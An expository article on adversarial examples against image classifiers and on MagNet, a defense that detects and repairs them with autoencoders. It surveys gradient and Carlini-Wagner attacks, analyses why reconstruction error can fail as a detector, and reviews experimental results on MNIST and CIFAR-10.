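# Detecting Adversarial Inputs by Reconstruction Error or Low Likelihood: MagNet and Related Defenses

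## Adversarial inputs and models of normal data

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that a classifier mislabels it while a person would not. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in 2013, when they added carefully computed noise that a person could hardly see to an image and a well-trained neural network mislabeled it. The finding matters wherever someone might benefit from a wrong label, as with road signs, malware or face recognition, and it prompted many proposed defenses.

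Some defenses against adversarial inputs train a model on normal data only. If the model reconstructs an input badly or gives it a low probability, the defense rejects the input as adversarial. Some versions also replace the input with a nearby one that looks more like the normal data, and classify that instead. *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017), the best-known of these defenses, uses autoencoders, neural networks that learn to copy their input, for both detection and replacement.

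### Classifiers and distortion

Research in this area often uses two small image datasets. MNIST contains 28×28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, so each image is a vector $x$ of 784 pixel values between 0 and 1. CIFAR-10 contains 32×32 color images of ten kinds of object, with three color values per pixel, so each image has 3,072 values. ImageNet is much larger and has a thousand classes.

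A neural-network classifier computes one raw score per class from $x$. These scores are the logits, written $Z(x)$. A final step, the softmax, turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$F(x)_i = \frac{\exp(Z(x)_i)}{\sum_j \exp(Z(x)_j)}$$

The label is the class with the largest value. When one logit is much larger than the others, its softmax value is so close to 1 that small changes to the input barely affect it. This is one reason the stronger attacks work on the logits directly.

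Whether a change to an input counts as slight depends on how it is measured. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the altered input and the original. The L2 norm of $\delta$ is its Euclidean length, the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. These norms can give very different values for the same change. Shifting every pixel of an MNIST digit by 0.1 gives an L-infinity distortion of 0.1, an L2 distortion of 2.8 and an L1 distortion of 78.4, while turning one pixel from black to white gives a distortion of 1 in all three. Some attacks instead limit the number of pixels changed, known as L0. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) built attacks for L0, L2 and L-infinity, and acknowledged that none of these measures matches human perception perfectly.

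### How gradient attacks work

Training a network means computing how its loss (a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability) changes with each weight, then adjusting the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and computes how the loss changes with each pixel. These rates of change make up the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which ordinary training software can compute in one pass.

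The simplest attack takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, keep only the sign of each slope and move every pixel by the same small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

Here $J$ is the loss and $y$ the correct label. No pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$, so $\varepsilon$ bounds the L-infinity distortion. Such small changes can have a large effect because they add up across pixels. If a unit in the network computes a weighted sum of $n$ pixels, and each pixel moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute value of the weights. With 784 pixels, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $m = 0.5$, the shift is about 39. On MNIST with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the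 one-step attack made one of the networks tested misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Networks are only roughly linear, so the gradient changes as the input moves. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps, each changing a pixel by 1 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. After each step they clipped every pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value and recomputed the gradient. This iterated attack fooled the classifier with much finer changes than the single-step attack, which at large $\varepsilon$ mostly covered the image in noise. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started the same procedure from random points within the permitted region, an attack known as projected gradient descent (PGD). They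 ran it from 100,000 starting points around each of a handful of test images, and the runs ended at nearly the same loss. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

These attacks fix a budget for distortion and look for the most damage within it. Carlini and Wagner turn the problem round and look for the smallest distortion that produces a chosen wrong class $t$. In the L2 version the attacker solves

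$$\text{minimize } \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \quad \text{with every pixel of } x+\delta \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

The difference inside $f$ is positive while another class has a higher logit than $t$, zero at a tie, and negative once $t$ leads. With $\kappa = 0$, $f$ stops falling at the tie, and the optimizer then only shrinks $\delta$. With $\kappa = 20$, $f$ keeps falling until the logit of $t$ leads by 20. The constant $c$ sets the weight of $f$ relative to the size of $\delta$. The input keeps its correct label if $c$ is too small, and ends up far from the original if $c$ is too large. Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest $c$ that works, with 20 rounds of binary search and 10,000 optimization steps in each. Their attack succeeded every time against defensive distillation, a training method that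 had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

The margin $\kappa$, often called the confidence, affects transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made on one model to fool another. At $\kappa = 0$ the input is at the boundary between classes, and a slight change may undo the attack, according to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). Examples made with a larger margin transfer better but require more distortion. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) report that on MNIST they needed an average L2 distortion of 2.05 to fool a network whose parameters they had, and 5.1 for a 98% success rate against a network they could not inspect.

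### Models of normal data

An autoencoder is a network made of an encoder, which turns $x$ into a code that is usually shorter, and a decoder, which produces an approximate copy $ae(x)$ from the code. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the average distance between input and copy over a set of normal examples. For a new input, the distance $\|x - ae(x)\|$ is the reconstruction error. A short code cannot describe every possible image, so it can capture only the regularities of the training data. The reconstruction error should therefore be low for inputs that resemble the training data and high for inputs that don't.

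A denoising autoencoder is trained on a harder task. Each input is corrupted, for instance by adding random noise to every pixel, and the network must reconstruct the clean original. *Denoising and Verification Cross-Layer Ensemble Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) explains the appeal for defense: an attack moves an input away from the region where normal data concentrate, and a network trained to undo corruption might move it back.

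Later defenses use generative models, which model the data distribution more fully and can produce new samples, compute an input's probability, or both. An autoregressive model predicts an image one pixel value at a time, each from the values before it. The product of the predicted probabilities, $p(x_1)\,p(x_2 \mid x_1)\,p(x_3 \mid x_1, x_2)\cdots$, is the exact likelihood of the whole image under the model.

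In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder maps each input to a range of plausible codes, and training keeps these codes close to a simple bell-shaped distribution. Decoding a random draw from that distribution gives a new sample. The exact likelihood of an input is impractical to compute, but the model provides a lower bound on it, equal to a term for reconstruction quality minus a penalty for codes that are unusual under that distribution.

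A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator. The discriminator is trained to distinguish these images from real ones, while the generator is trained to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. A GAN can generate samples, but it does not provide the likelihood of a given image.

A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that adds random noise to images in many small steps until only noise remains. It can then generate a new image from pure noise or return a cleaned version of a partly noised input.

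### The manifold assumption

All these defenses rely on the same assumptions about the data. Most lists of 784 pixel values look like static. Those that look like digits vary in a limited number of ways, such as slant, stroke width and shape, so researchers suppose that they lie on or near a lower-dimensional region of the space of all images, called the data manifold. The defenses assume that adversarial examples lie off this manifold, because handwriting would not produce the attacker's noise. They also assume that a model trained only on normal data can be used to detect whether an input lies near the manifold. Later attacks cast doubt on all of these assumptions.

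Some early evidence fits this view. Goodfellow and colleagues varied $\varepsilon$ over a wide range for a single digit and found correct labels only in a narrow band around the original. They also gave a network 10,000 images of pure random noise, and in 98.35% of cases it assigned more than 50% probability to some digit. A classifier that cannot answer "none of these" would clearly benefit from a separate detector that can. A less encouraging result came from their attack on a classifier built on a generative model, where the one-step attack raised the error rate from 0.88% to 97.5%. The experiment measured only the labels, so it doesn't show whether the altered digits had a low probability under the model, but it does show that modeling the data does not by itself make a classifier resistant.

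Detecting adversarial inputs with a model of normal data was especially appealing in 2017 because the obvious alternative generalized poorly. That alternative is to generate adversarial examples with a known attack and train a second network to separate them from normal inputs. *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins* (Gong, Wang and Ku, 2017) did this on CIFAR-10 with the one-step attack at $\varepsilon = 0.03$. The detector caught 99.97% of adversarial examples at that $\varepsilon$ but only 0.3% at $\varepsilon = 0.01$. It also failed on JSMA, an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount, and a detector trained on JSMA failed on the one-step attack.

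Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached their detector to the inner layers of the classifier and saw a milder version of the same thing. On ten classes of ImageNet, a detector trained on the one-step attack was 89% accurate against that attack but 61% accurate against DeepFool, which moves an input in steps toward the nearest class boundary. Guessing would give 50%. Detectors trained on small distortions or stronger attacks generally transferred to large distortions and weaker attacks, but transferred much less well in the other direction.

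A detector trained on adversarial examples can work against more than one attack. Grosse and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, found that training on JSMA also helped against the one-step attack, and Gong and colleagues' detector handled both attacks after training on both. But the defender still has to guess in advance what the attacker will do. This was Meng and Chen's main argument for training only on normal examples, since a detector trained that way can't overfit to a particular attack.

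### What the attacker knows, and how to count errors

An oblivious attacker knows the classifier but not that a defense exists. A gray-box attacker knows everything about the defense except its trained parameters, and can train a substitute of the same design, hoping that attacks on it transfer to the real defense. A white-box attacker knows the whole defense, including its parameters. The names vary between papers. Meng and Chen call the oblivious setting "blackbox", while Carlini and Wagner use "black-box" for the gray-box setting. An adaptive attack is designed to defeat the particular defense it faces.

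A detector can catch nearly all adversarial examples from an attacker unaware of it and none from an attacker who targets it. Gong and colleagues had reported that their detector withstood a second round of attacks. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner retrained it on examples from their own attack, and it caught 98% of new ones from an oblivious attacker. When they merged the classifier and detector into one function and attacked that, they succeeded every time, and the average L2 distortion on MNIST rose only from 2.05 to 2.31. Against Metzen's detector they also tried the gray-box setting, with a substitute trained on separate data. Low-margin examples transferred 84% of the time, and high-margin ones 98%, with 28% more distortion.

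A detector's false positive rate is the share of normal inputs it wrongly rejects. Most detectors compute a score, such as reconstruction error, and reject inputs whose score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more adversarial inputs, which raises the true positive rate, but it also rejects more normal ones. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every threshold. The area under this curve, the AUC, is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing.

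A detector can have a good AUC and still be useless, because in practice only its performance at very low false positive rates matters. If one input in a thousand is adversarial, a false positive rate of 1% means about ten false alarms for every adversarial input caught. Carlini and Wagner think a defender would need a rate well below 1%. When they tested Metzen's detector on their attack, the best version they could train caught 81% of adversarial inputs but also rejected 28% of normal ones. The detector had caught 99% of adversarial inputs from simpler attacks.

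### A forerunner from 2014

Gu and Rigazio put an autoencoder in front of a classifier three years before MagNet, in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2014). On MNIST, each of their four small networks misclassified nearly 100% of the adversarial examples made for it. Blurring the inputs helped only partly. With a wide filter, the convolutional network's error on adversarial examples fell to 43.8%, but its error on clean digits rose from 0.9% to 4.0%.

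A denoising autoencoder did far better. Gu and Rigazio trained it with random noise of standard deviation 0.1 on each pixel and no adversarial examples, yet placing it in front of the networks cut their error on adversarial inputs to between 4.9% and 11.5%. An autoencoder trained on adversarial examples did somewhat better, with errors between 2.2% and 9.2%.

Gu and Rigazio then attacked the autoencoder and classifier together as one longer network. This is possible because the gradient passes through the autoencoder as it does through any other layers. The new adversarial examples needed only about half as much distortion as the old ones. On the paper's per-pixel measure, the average distortion was 0.084 to 0.098 for the four classifiers alone and 0.038 to 0.051 for the combined networks. The combined networks' figures are for the autoencoder trained on adversarial examples. Gu and Rigazio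 report the same weakness for the denoising autoencoder but give no numbers.

They attribute this to the autoencoder learning without any knowledge of the classification task, which gives it blind spots of its own. They concluded that the whole classifier had to be trained differently, and proposed a network trained with a penalty that discourages its layers from reacting sharply to small changes. The attack still succeeded every time on this network, though it now needed an average distortion of 0.102 to 0.107.

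## How MagNet detects and repairs inputs with autoencoders

Gu and Rigazio gave up on putting an autoencoder in front of an unchanged classifier. Three years later, Meng and Chen returned to this design with MagNet and added a way to reject inputs. MagNet uses only the output of the classifier's last layer, not its other internals, so a defender can put MagNet in front of an existing network without retraining the network.

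An input first goes to one or more detectors, and MagNet rejects it if any of them flags it. Otherwise, the reformer, which is also an autoencoder, replaces the input with its reconstruction, and the classifier labels the reconstruction. The name comes from the paper's comparison of normal data to a magnet and inputs to iron particles. The magnet can pull in nearby particles but cannot move distant ones.

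MagNet's detectors and reformer address two explanations of why classifiers make mistakes. The detectors are meant for inputs that lie far from the normal data, such as an image with no digit in it, which a digit classifier must still label. The reformer is meant for inputs that lie close to the normal data, where training did little to determine the classifier's output.

Meng and Chen define an input as adversarial if the classifier disagrees with a person about it and the process that generates normal data would almost never produce it. A genuine photograph that the classifier gets wrong therefore counts as an ordinary error. This restriction is sensible for a defense that learns only what normal inputs look like, but it puts adversarial inputs off the data manifold by definition. Whether the inputs that attackers actually make lie off the manifold is an empirical question.

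### Rejecting inputs with a large reconstruction error

The simpler kind of detector computes the reconstruction error $E(x) = \|x - ae(x)\|_p$ in the L1 or L2 norm and rejects $x$ when the error exceeds a threshold $t_{re}$. Meng and Chen use the error to estimate the distance to the manifold.

The choice of norm affects which reconstruction errors look large. Suppose an autoencoder gets every pixel of an MNIST digit wrong by 0.01. The L1 error is 7.84 and the L2 error is 0.28. If it instead gets only one pixel wrong, by 0.8, both errors are 0.8. The small error spread over every pixel is therefore much larger than the single-pixel error under L1, but smaller under L2. Meng and Chen used one detector of each type on MNIST to cover both cases, and only the L1 norm on CIFAR-10.

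MagNet sets each detector's threshold using 5,000 normal images held out of training, with the false positive rate limited to 0.1% for MNIST and 0.5% for CIFAR-10. The threshold should be as low as that limit permits. The paper says "highest", evidently a slip, since raising the threshold can only reduce false positives. An MNIST detector may reject at most 5 of the validation digits, and the CIFAR-10 detector at most 25 of the photographs. The MNIST thresholds thus depend on a few badly reconstructed digits, and the false positive rate on new digits could plausibly be anywhere from half the target to double.

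This calculation uses no adversarial examples, so the defender can choose the false alarm rate but must accept the detection rate that results.

### Comparing the classifier's output before and after reconstruction

An attack that changes an image very little may also leave a very small reconstruction error. For these cases, Meng and Chen compare the classifier's softmax output on the input, $f(x)$, with its output on the reconstruction, $f(ae(x))$. A normal image and its reconstruction are nearly the same, so the two outputs should be similar. The attacker has tuned an adversarial image to one particular point in input space, and a slight move away from that point can change the output a great deal. Meng and Chen observed such large changes even when the reconstruction error was small.

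To measure the change they use the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the classes, with average $M = \frac{1}{2}(P+Q)$, it is

$$JSD(P \parallel Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(P \parallel M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(Q \parallel M), \qquad D_{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_i P(i) \log \frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ becomes infinite if $Q$ gives zero probability to a class that has nonzero probability under $P$. The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each distribution with the average of the two. It is 0 when the two outputs are identical and reaches its maximum, about 0.69 with natural logarithms, when no class has nonzero probability in both.

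A direct application of this formula ran into a numerical problem, because the softmax value of a class with a large lead is close to 1. If the same class still has a large lead after reconstruction, the divergence is close to 0, however much the logits have moved. Meng and Chen therefore divide every logit by a temperature $T > 1$ before the softmax:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(l)_i = \frac{\exp(l_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(l_j/T)}$$

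The table shows the effect in a calculation with only two classes. It gives the divergence for two inputs whose leading class stays the same after reconstruction but loses much of its lead, which is the difference between the two logits.

| Lead on the input | Lead on the reconstruction | T = 1 | T = 10 | T = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0.00002 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 60 | below 10⁻²⁶ | 0.0008 | 0.013 |

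At $T = 1$ both rows are practically zero. At $T = 10$ the input with the modest lead stands out, and at $T = 40$ the one with the large lead does. A lead of 100 is realistic because a Carlini-Wagner attacker sets the lead through the confidence $\kappa$, and Meng and Chen tried values up to 100 on CIFAR-10. Of the two divergence detectors they ran there, the one at temperature 10 was more accurate against low-confidence examples and the one at 40 was more accurate against high-confidence examples, which agrees with the table.

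Because it uses a temperature, the divergence detector needs the classifier's logits, which cannot be recovered from a softmax output that has been rounded to 1. A defender who can obtain only the final probabilities of someone else's classifier could run the reconstruction-error detector but could not reliably run the divergence detector.

MagNet rejects an input if any detector flags it, so the detectors' false alarms can add up. On CIFAR-10 it used one error detector, limited to rejecting 0.5% of normal images, and two divergence detectors, limited to 1% each, so together they could reject up to 2.5%. On MNIST the two error detectors were enough for high accuracy, so Meng and Chen left out the divergence detectors.

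### Replacing the inputs that pass

Meng and Chen set two requirements for a reformer. It should not change the classifier's answer on normal inputs, and it should bring adversarial inputs close to normal ones. Adding random noise to every input is a crude way to disrupt an attacker's changes, but it treats all images alike and so harms normal ones too. An autoencoder trained on normal images should do better on both requirements.

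Meng and Chen illustrate this with MNIST digits altered by Carlini and Wagner's L-infinity attack. Before reconstruction, the difference between the altered digit and the original has no prominent pattern. Afterwards, the remaining difference has the shape of the digit. The autoencoder has replaced the attacker's changes with its own reconstruction errors, which follow the strokes and presumably do less harm to classification. Meng and Chen trained the classifier on original images, not reconstructions, and added the reformer afterwards, so reconstruction slightly reduces accuracy on normal inputs.

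In their conference slides for *A Two-Pronged Defense against Adversarial Examples*, Meng and Chen present the division of labor between the detectors and the reformer as a dilemma for the attacker. A large distortion transfers better from one network to another but is easier to notice, so the detectors should catch it. A small distortion escapes the detectors, but the reformer should undo it. If some distortions are too large for the reformer to undo but too small for the detectors to catch, an attacker can aim for that range.

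### A worked example in the plane

A small example with two-coordinate inputs $(a, b)$ shows all the parts. Normal inputs lie on the horizontal axis, so $b = 0$, and the correct label is the sign of $a$. The classifier outputs the sign of $a + 10b$. It is right on every normal input but far too sensitive to $b$, whose weight the normal data did not determine. The autoencoder has learned the axis and maps $(a, b)$ to $(a, 0)$, so the reconstruction error is $|b|$. The detector rejects any input with an error above 0.1.

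An attacker starts from $(0.3, 0)$, which the classifier correctly labels positive. Moving to $(0.3, -0.04)$ gives a score of $0.3 - 0.4 = -0.1$, so the classifier alone would label the input negative. The reconstruction error is 0.04, so the detector accepts the input. The reformer then maps it back to $(0.3, 0)$, where the score is 0.3 and the label is correct. A divergence detector could also have used the change in the score's sign, which took a move of only 0.04.

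Suppose the attacker instead moves further, to $(0.3, -0.2)$. The score is $-1.7$, so the mistake is much more confident and more likely to carry over to a similar classifier. The reconstruction error is 0.2, so the detector rejects the input.

The same holds for any starting point, so MagNet has no weakness in this plane. Reversing the label of $(a, 0)$ with a vertical move takes a distance of more than $a/10$. For $a$ below 1, the attacker can do this without triggering the detector, but the reformer then undoes the move. For larger $a$, the move must be longer than 0.1, so the detector rejects the input. Moving along the axis past zero changes both MagNet's answer and the correct label.

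This autoencoder returns every point to the axis, however far away it is, so the reformer would also have repaired $(0.3, -0.2)$ if the detector had not rejected it. The detector is useful only when reconstructions become unreliable far from the normal data, as one would expect of a network trained only on normal images.

The example also shows how closely the detector and the reformer depend on each other. The reconstruction error is the distance between the input and its copy, so when one autoencoder does both jobs, it equals the distance the reformer moves the input. An accepted input therefore moves by no more than the threshold, and the reformer cannot fully undo a distortion larger than that. Any part of the attacker's change that the autoencoder leaves in place adds nothing to the error, so a flaw in the autoencoder weakens both the detector and the reformer. The MNIST defense is close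 to using one autoencoder for both jobs, since its L1-norm detector and its reformer have the same design. Separate autoencoders would help to the extent that they fail on different inputs.

### What reconstruction error measures

Meng and Chen explicitly assumed that some functions measure the distance from an input to the manifold, and that others move an input closer to it without changing it much. They took MagNet's results as evidence that autoencoders approximate both kinds of function, but acknowledged that the attacks they tried may have been too weak.

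The reconstruction error measures how badly the autoencoder copies an input. Training lowers this error on normal images but does not raise it on other inputs, so the autoencoder copies most normal data well and may copy many other inputs well too.

In the plane, if the normal data lie between $-1$ and $1$ on the axis, the point $(1000, 0)$ is nothing like them, yet the autoencoder copies it perfectly. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that this happens in general for linear autoencoders, which have no nonlinear function between layers. A fully trained one projects its input onto a flat surface through the data, the same surface that principal component analysis would find. Any point on this surface projects to itself and has zero error. The surface has no edges, so such a point can be arbitrarily far from every training example.

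The behavior of nonlinear networks is less simple and depends largely on the function each unit applies to its weighted sum. ReLU, the most common choice, outputs zero for negative sums and leaves positive ones unchanged. Beyond the edge of the data, no more ReLU units switch on or off, so the network behaves like a linear one there and can have the same problem. Bouman and Heskes found such regions in small networks trained on points in the plane, and in one case the error far outside the data was lower than in much of the area the data occupied. MagNet's autoencoders use sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large inputs. In the same experiments, sigmoid networks did not reconstruct distant points well, but they had a band of low error between two separate clusters of data.

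For images, they trained an autoencoder with a two-number code on the MNIST digits 4, 5 and 7. They scanned the possible codes, decoded one that lay away from the codes of the training digits, and ran the resulting image through the autoencoder. The image looked like none of the three digits, but its reconstruction error was only 0.014, compared with at least 8.47 for every training digit. This happens because a decoder with a two-number code can produce only a two-dimensional surface of images, which contains every image the decoder makes but does not exactly match real digits.

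These images show that an abnormal image can have a very low reconstruction error, even when the autoencoder forces the data through a tiny code. They are not yet an attack on a defended classifier, since they are not slight alterations of a given digit. The effect also did not appear in every run. It depended on the random starting weights and the choice of digits, and sometimes appeared or disappeared from one round of training to the next.

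Denoising autoencoders, the type that MagNet uses on CIFAR-10, have an exact theory. Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, consider a network trained to remove Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, with unlimited capacity and data. If $p$ is the probability density of the normal data, then for small $\sigma$ the best reconstruction is

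$$r(x) = x + \sigma^2 \, \frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial x} + o(\sigma^2)$$

where the last term is negligible next to $\sigma^2$. The copy moves in the direction in which the data become denser, which is what a reformer should do. The reconstruction error is then about $\sigma^2$ times the steepness of $\log p$ at $x$. It depends on the slope and not on the height, and the slope is zero at the top of a hill and also at the bottom of a valley.

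Suppose the data lie on a line in two equal clusters, centered at $-1$ and $1$, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. Almost no data fall near the midpoint, 0, where the density is about 1/1,500 of its peak value. By symmetry, the slope of the log density is zero there, so the ideal autoencoder returns 0 unchanged and the error is zero. At 0.75, a typical point in the right-hand cluster, the slope is 4 and the error is about $4\sigma^2$. A detector based on this error would therefore rate the midpoint as more normal than a typical data point. Alain and Bengio found the same pattern in a network trained on data along a spiral in the plane: the error was low on the spiral and low again halfway between its arms.

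Image data probably have many such valleys. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review of how networks learn to describe their inputs, notes that real data may form several disconnected manifolds of different dimension. If the ten kinds of digit are partly separate, a valley lies between every pair, and an attacker who wants a 4 to pass for a 9 may have to move the image into one.

### Hidden layers as large as the image

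Accounts of MagNet usually explain it through compression. *Security Matters* (2018), a survey of the field, describes an autoencoder that learns a manifold of perhaps 10 or 50 dimensions within MNIST's 784-dimensional input space. The architectures that Meng and Chen list have no such bottleneck, a layer much smaller than the input. Each convolutional layer computes three values per position from a 3×3 neighborhood. The sizes below assume that these layers preserve the image's width and height, as they must for the output to match the input.

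| Autoencoder | Values in the image | Smallest hidden layer | Measure against overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L1 detector and reformer | 784 | 14×14×3 = 588 | weight penalty of 10⁻⁹ |
| MNIST, L2 detector | 784 | 28×28×3 = 2,352 | weight penalty of 10⁻⁹ |
| CIFAR-10, detectors and reformer | 3,072 | 32×32×3 = 3,072 | noise in training |

Only the L1 detector on MNIST has a pooling step, which averages blocks of four pixels, and even there the smallest layer has three quarters as many values as the image. The CIFAR-10 design has no pooling and its hidden layers are as large as the image, so it could pass each color value through almost unchanged and copy nearly any input. Of the listed measures, only the noise in training works against this. This is an inference from the tables, and Meng and Chen do not discuss it. By the same reasoning, the L2 detector on MNIST is more prone to copying,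 because it has a hidden layer three times the size of the image, no noise, and a penalty too small to matter much.

These networks are also tiny. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder has three layers of 3×3 filters and about 250 parameters, assuming three output channels (the table lists one, which cannot be right for a color image). Each output pixel depends on a 7×7 patch of the input. Such a network is closer to a learned smoothing filter. It can model the manifold of small patches, but it cannot represent what a frog or a truck looks like.

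The noise discourages the network from copying its input. Meng and Chen added Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.025 to each value, so a network that copied its noisy input would have an average squared error of $3{,}072 \times 0.025^2 = 1.92$ per image. The network can lower this error by using neighboring pixels to remove some of the noise. Alain and Bengio's spiral experiment suggests that noise can be enough to prevent copying without a bottleneck, since their network had 1,000 hidden units for a two-dimensional input and still learned to move inputs back toward the data. However, they trained it several times and showed only the two best-looking results. In a failed run, the network moved inputs correctly near the spiral but not farther away, where it had had too little training.

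How much of an attacker's change such a network removes depends on how much normal images vary in the direction of that change. If they vary as a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, the best possible denoiser multiplies any displacement in that direction by $s^2/(s^2+\sigma^2)$. With $\sigma = 0.025$, it keeps 4% of the change when $s = 0.005$ and 94% when $s = 0.1$. An ideal autoencoder trained with this noise therefore removes most of a change only in directions where normal images hardly vary. The detector measures only the part removed, so when $s = 0.1$ the reconstruction error is 6% of the attacker's change. In the plane, an autoencoder that kept 94% of $b$ would turn $(0.3, -0.04)$ into $(0.3, -0.0376)$, which the classifier still labels negative, and the error would be 0.0024.

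Some evidence suggests that large hidden layers are less harmful than this reasoning implies. In *Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?*, Yong and Brintrup (2022) tested the common belief that a network without a bottleneck learns the identity function, which returns every input unchanged. They removed the bottleneck in two ways, by making the code at least as large as the input and by adding skip connections, which carry the output of early layers directly to the decoder. On two-dimensional data, a network with a 100-number code still had clearly higher error away from the training data. They attribute this to the network's nonlinearity and the mild regularizing effect of ordinary training.

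Their image results need more care because the networks with enlarged codes still had a bottleneck, a layer of 100 units next to the code. The skip connections bypass that layer. With CIFAR-10 as normal data and photographs of house numbers as anomalies, a plain autoencoder had an AUC of 0.686 with its bottleneck and 0.816 with skip connections. With pictures of clothing as normal data and MNIST digits as anomalies, skip connections lowered the AUC from 0.986 to 0.912. A network that copied every input would score about 0.5 in both tests, so these networks had not learned to copy everything.

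But Yong and Brintrup's anomalies were whole images of a different kind, which a network can reconstruct badly for many reasons. An adversarial image may differ from a normal one by a hundredth of the brightness range per pixel, and a network can reconstruct house numbers badly yet still accurately reproduce a change that small.

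## MagNet against attackers who do not know it is there

In their main experiment, Meng and Chen tested MagNet against an oblivious attacker. They computed adversarial examples against the undefended classifier, then ran them through the classifier with MagNet in front. The attacks were untargeted, so any wrong label counted as a success. Untargeted attacks are a harder test than attacks aimed at one chosen class because they need less distortion and transfer better.

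By the paper's definition, MagNet handles an adversarial input correctly if a detector rejects it or if the classifier labels it correctly after the reformer processes it. MagNet handles a normal input correctly only if no detector rejects it and the classifier labels it correctly.

| Inputs | MNIST, no defense | MNIST, MagNet | CIFAR-10, no defense | CIFAR-10, MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 99.4% | 99.1% | 90.6% | 86.8% |
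| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 0.0% | 99.5% | 0.0% | 93.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L-infinity | 0.0% | 99.8% | 0.0% | 83.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L0 | 0.0% | 92.0% | 0.0% | 77.5% |
| DeepFool | 19.1% | 99.4% | 4.5% | 93.4% |

MagNet's scores on normal and adversarial inputs are not comparable, because rejecting an input counts as a success only when the input is adversarial. On CIFAR-10, MagNet scored 99.9% against the one-step attack and 86.8% on normal images. A defense that rejected every input would score 100% against every attack and 0% on normal inputs.

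On CIFAR-10, MagNet raises the share of normal photographs handled wrongly from 9.4% to 13.2%, which is 40% more errors, though Meng and Chen call the loss on normal inputs small. The detectors' false positive limits add up to only 2.5%, so the reformer probably caused some of the increase by changing correct labels.

The full experiment covered ten attacks per dataset, generated by four algorithms with different norms and strengths. Some were very weak. For example, the one-step attack on MNIST changed each pixel by at most 0.005 or 0.01, and the undefended classifier still labeled 96.8% and 91.1% of the resulting images correctly. MagNet's 100% on these inputs is therefore weak evidence that it works, since most of them did not fool the classifier anyway. The Carlini-Wagner results are stronger evidence because that attack always succeeded against the undefended classifier.

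### The dip at middling confidence

Meng and Chen also varied the confidence $\kappa$ of the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack, from 0 to 40 on MNIST and from 0 to 100 on CIFAR-10. As intended, the reformer repaired most low-confidence examples and the detectors caught most high-confidence ones. But on CIFAR-10 the reformer weakened before the detectors became effective, so accuracy dipped at intermediate confidence levels. Meng and Chen call this dip a window of opportunity for the attacker. Accuracy still remained above 80% at every confidence level on CIFAR-10 and above 99% on MNIST, where no dip appeared.

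Hsu, Lu and colleagues (2018) trained MagNet themselves with the same architecture and training settings, and in *On the Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* they report a deeper dip in accuracy at intermediate $\kappa$. On CIFAR-10, their MagNet handled 80.1% of Carlini-Wagner examples correctly at $\kappa = 0$, 48.0% at 20 and 97.3% at 80. On MNIST, the figure fell from 98.7% at $\kappa = 0$ to 90.0% at 15 and recovered to 98.5% at 40.

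In *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, an overlapping group, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), report that they could not reproduce the original results, although Meng had helped them understand the training procedure. They do not identify the cause, but part of the gap may come from their weaker CIFAR-10 classifier, which was 86.9% accurate on normal images, compared with 90.6% in the MagNet paper.

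In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) ran MagNet's detectors without the reformer on examples from about ten attacks, with 100 images for each. On MNIST, the detectors caught 91.8% of the adversarial examples and rejected 0.4% of normal images. On CIFAR-10, they caught 50.4% and rejected 1.3%.

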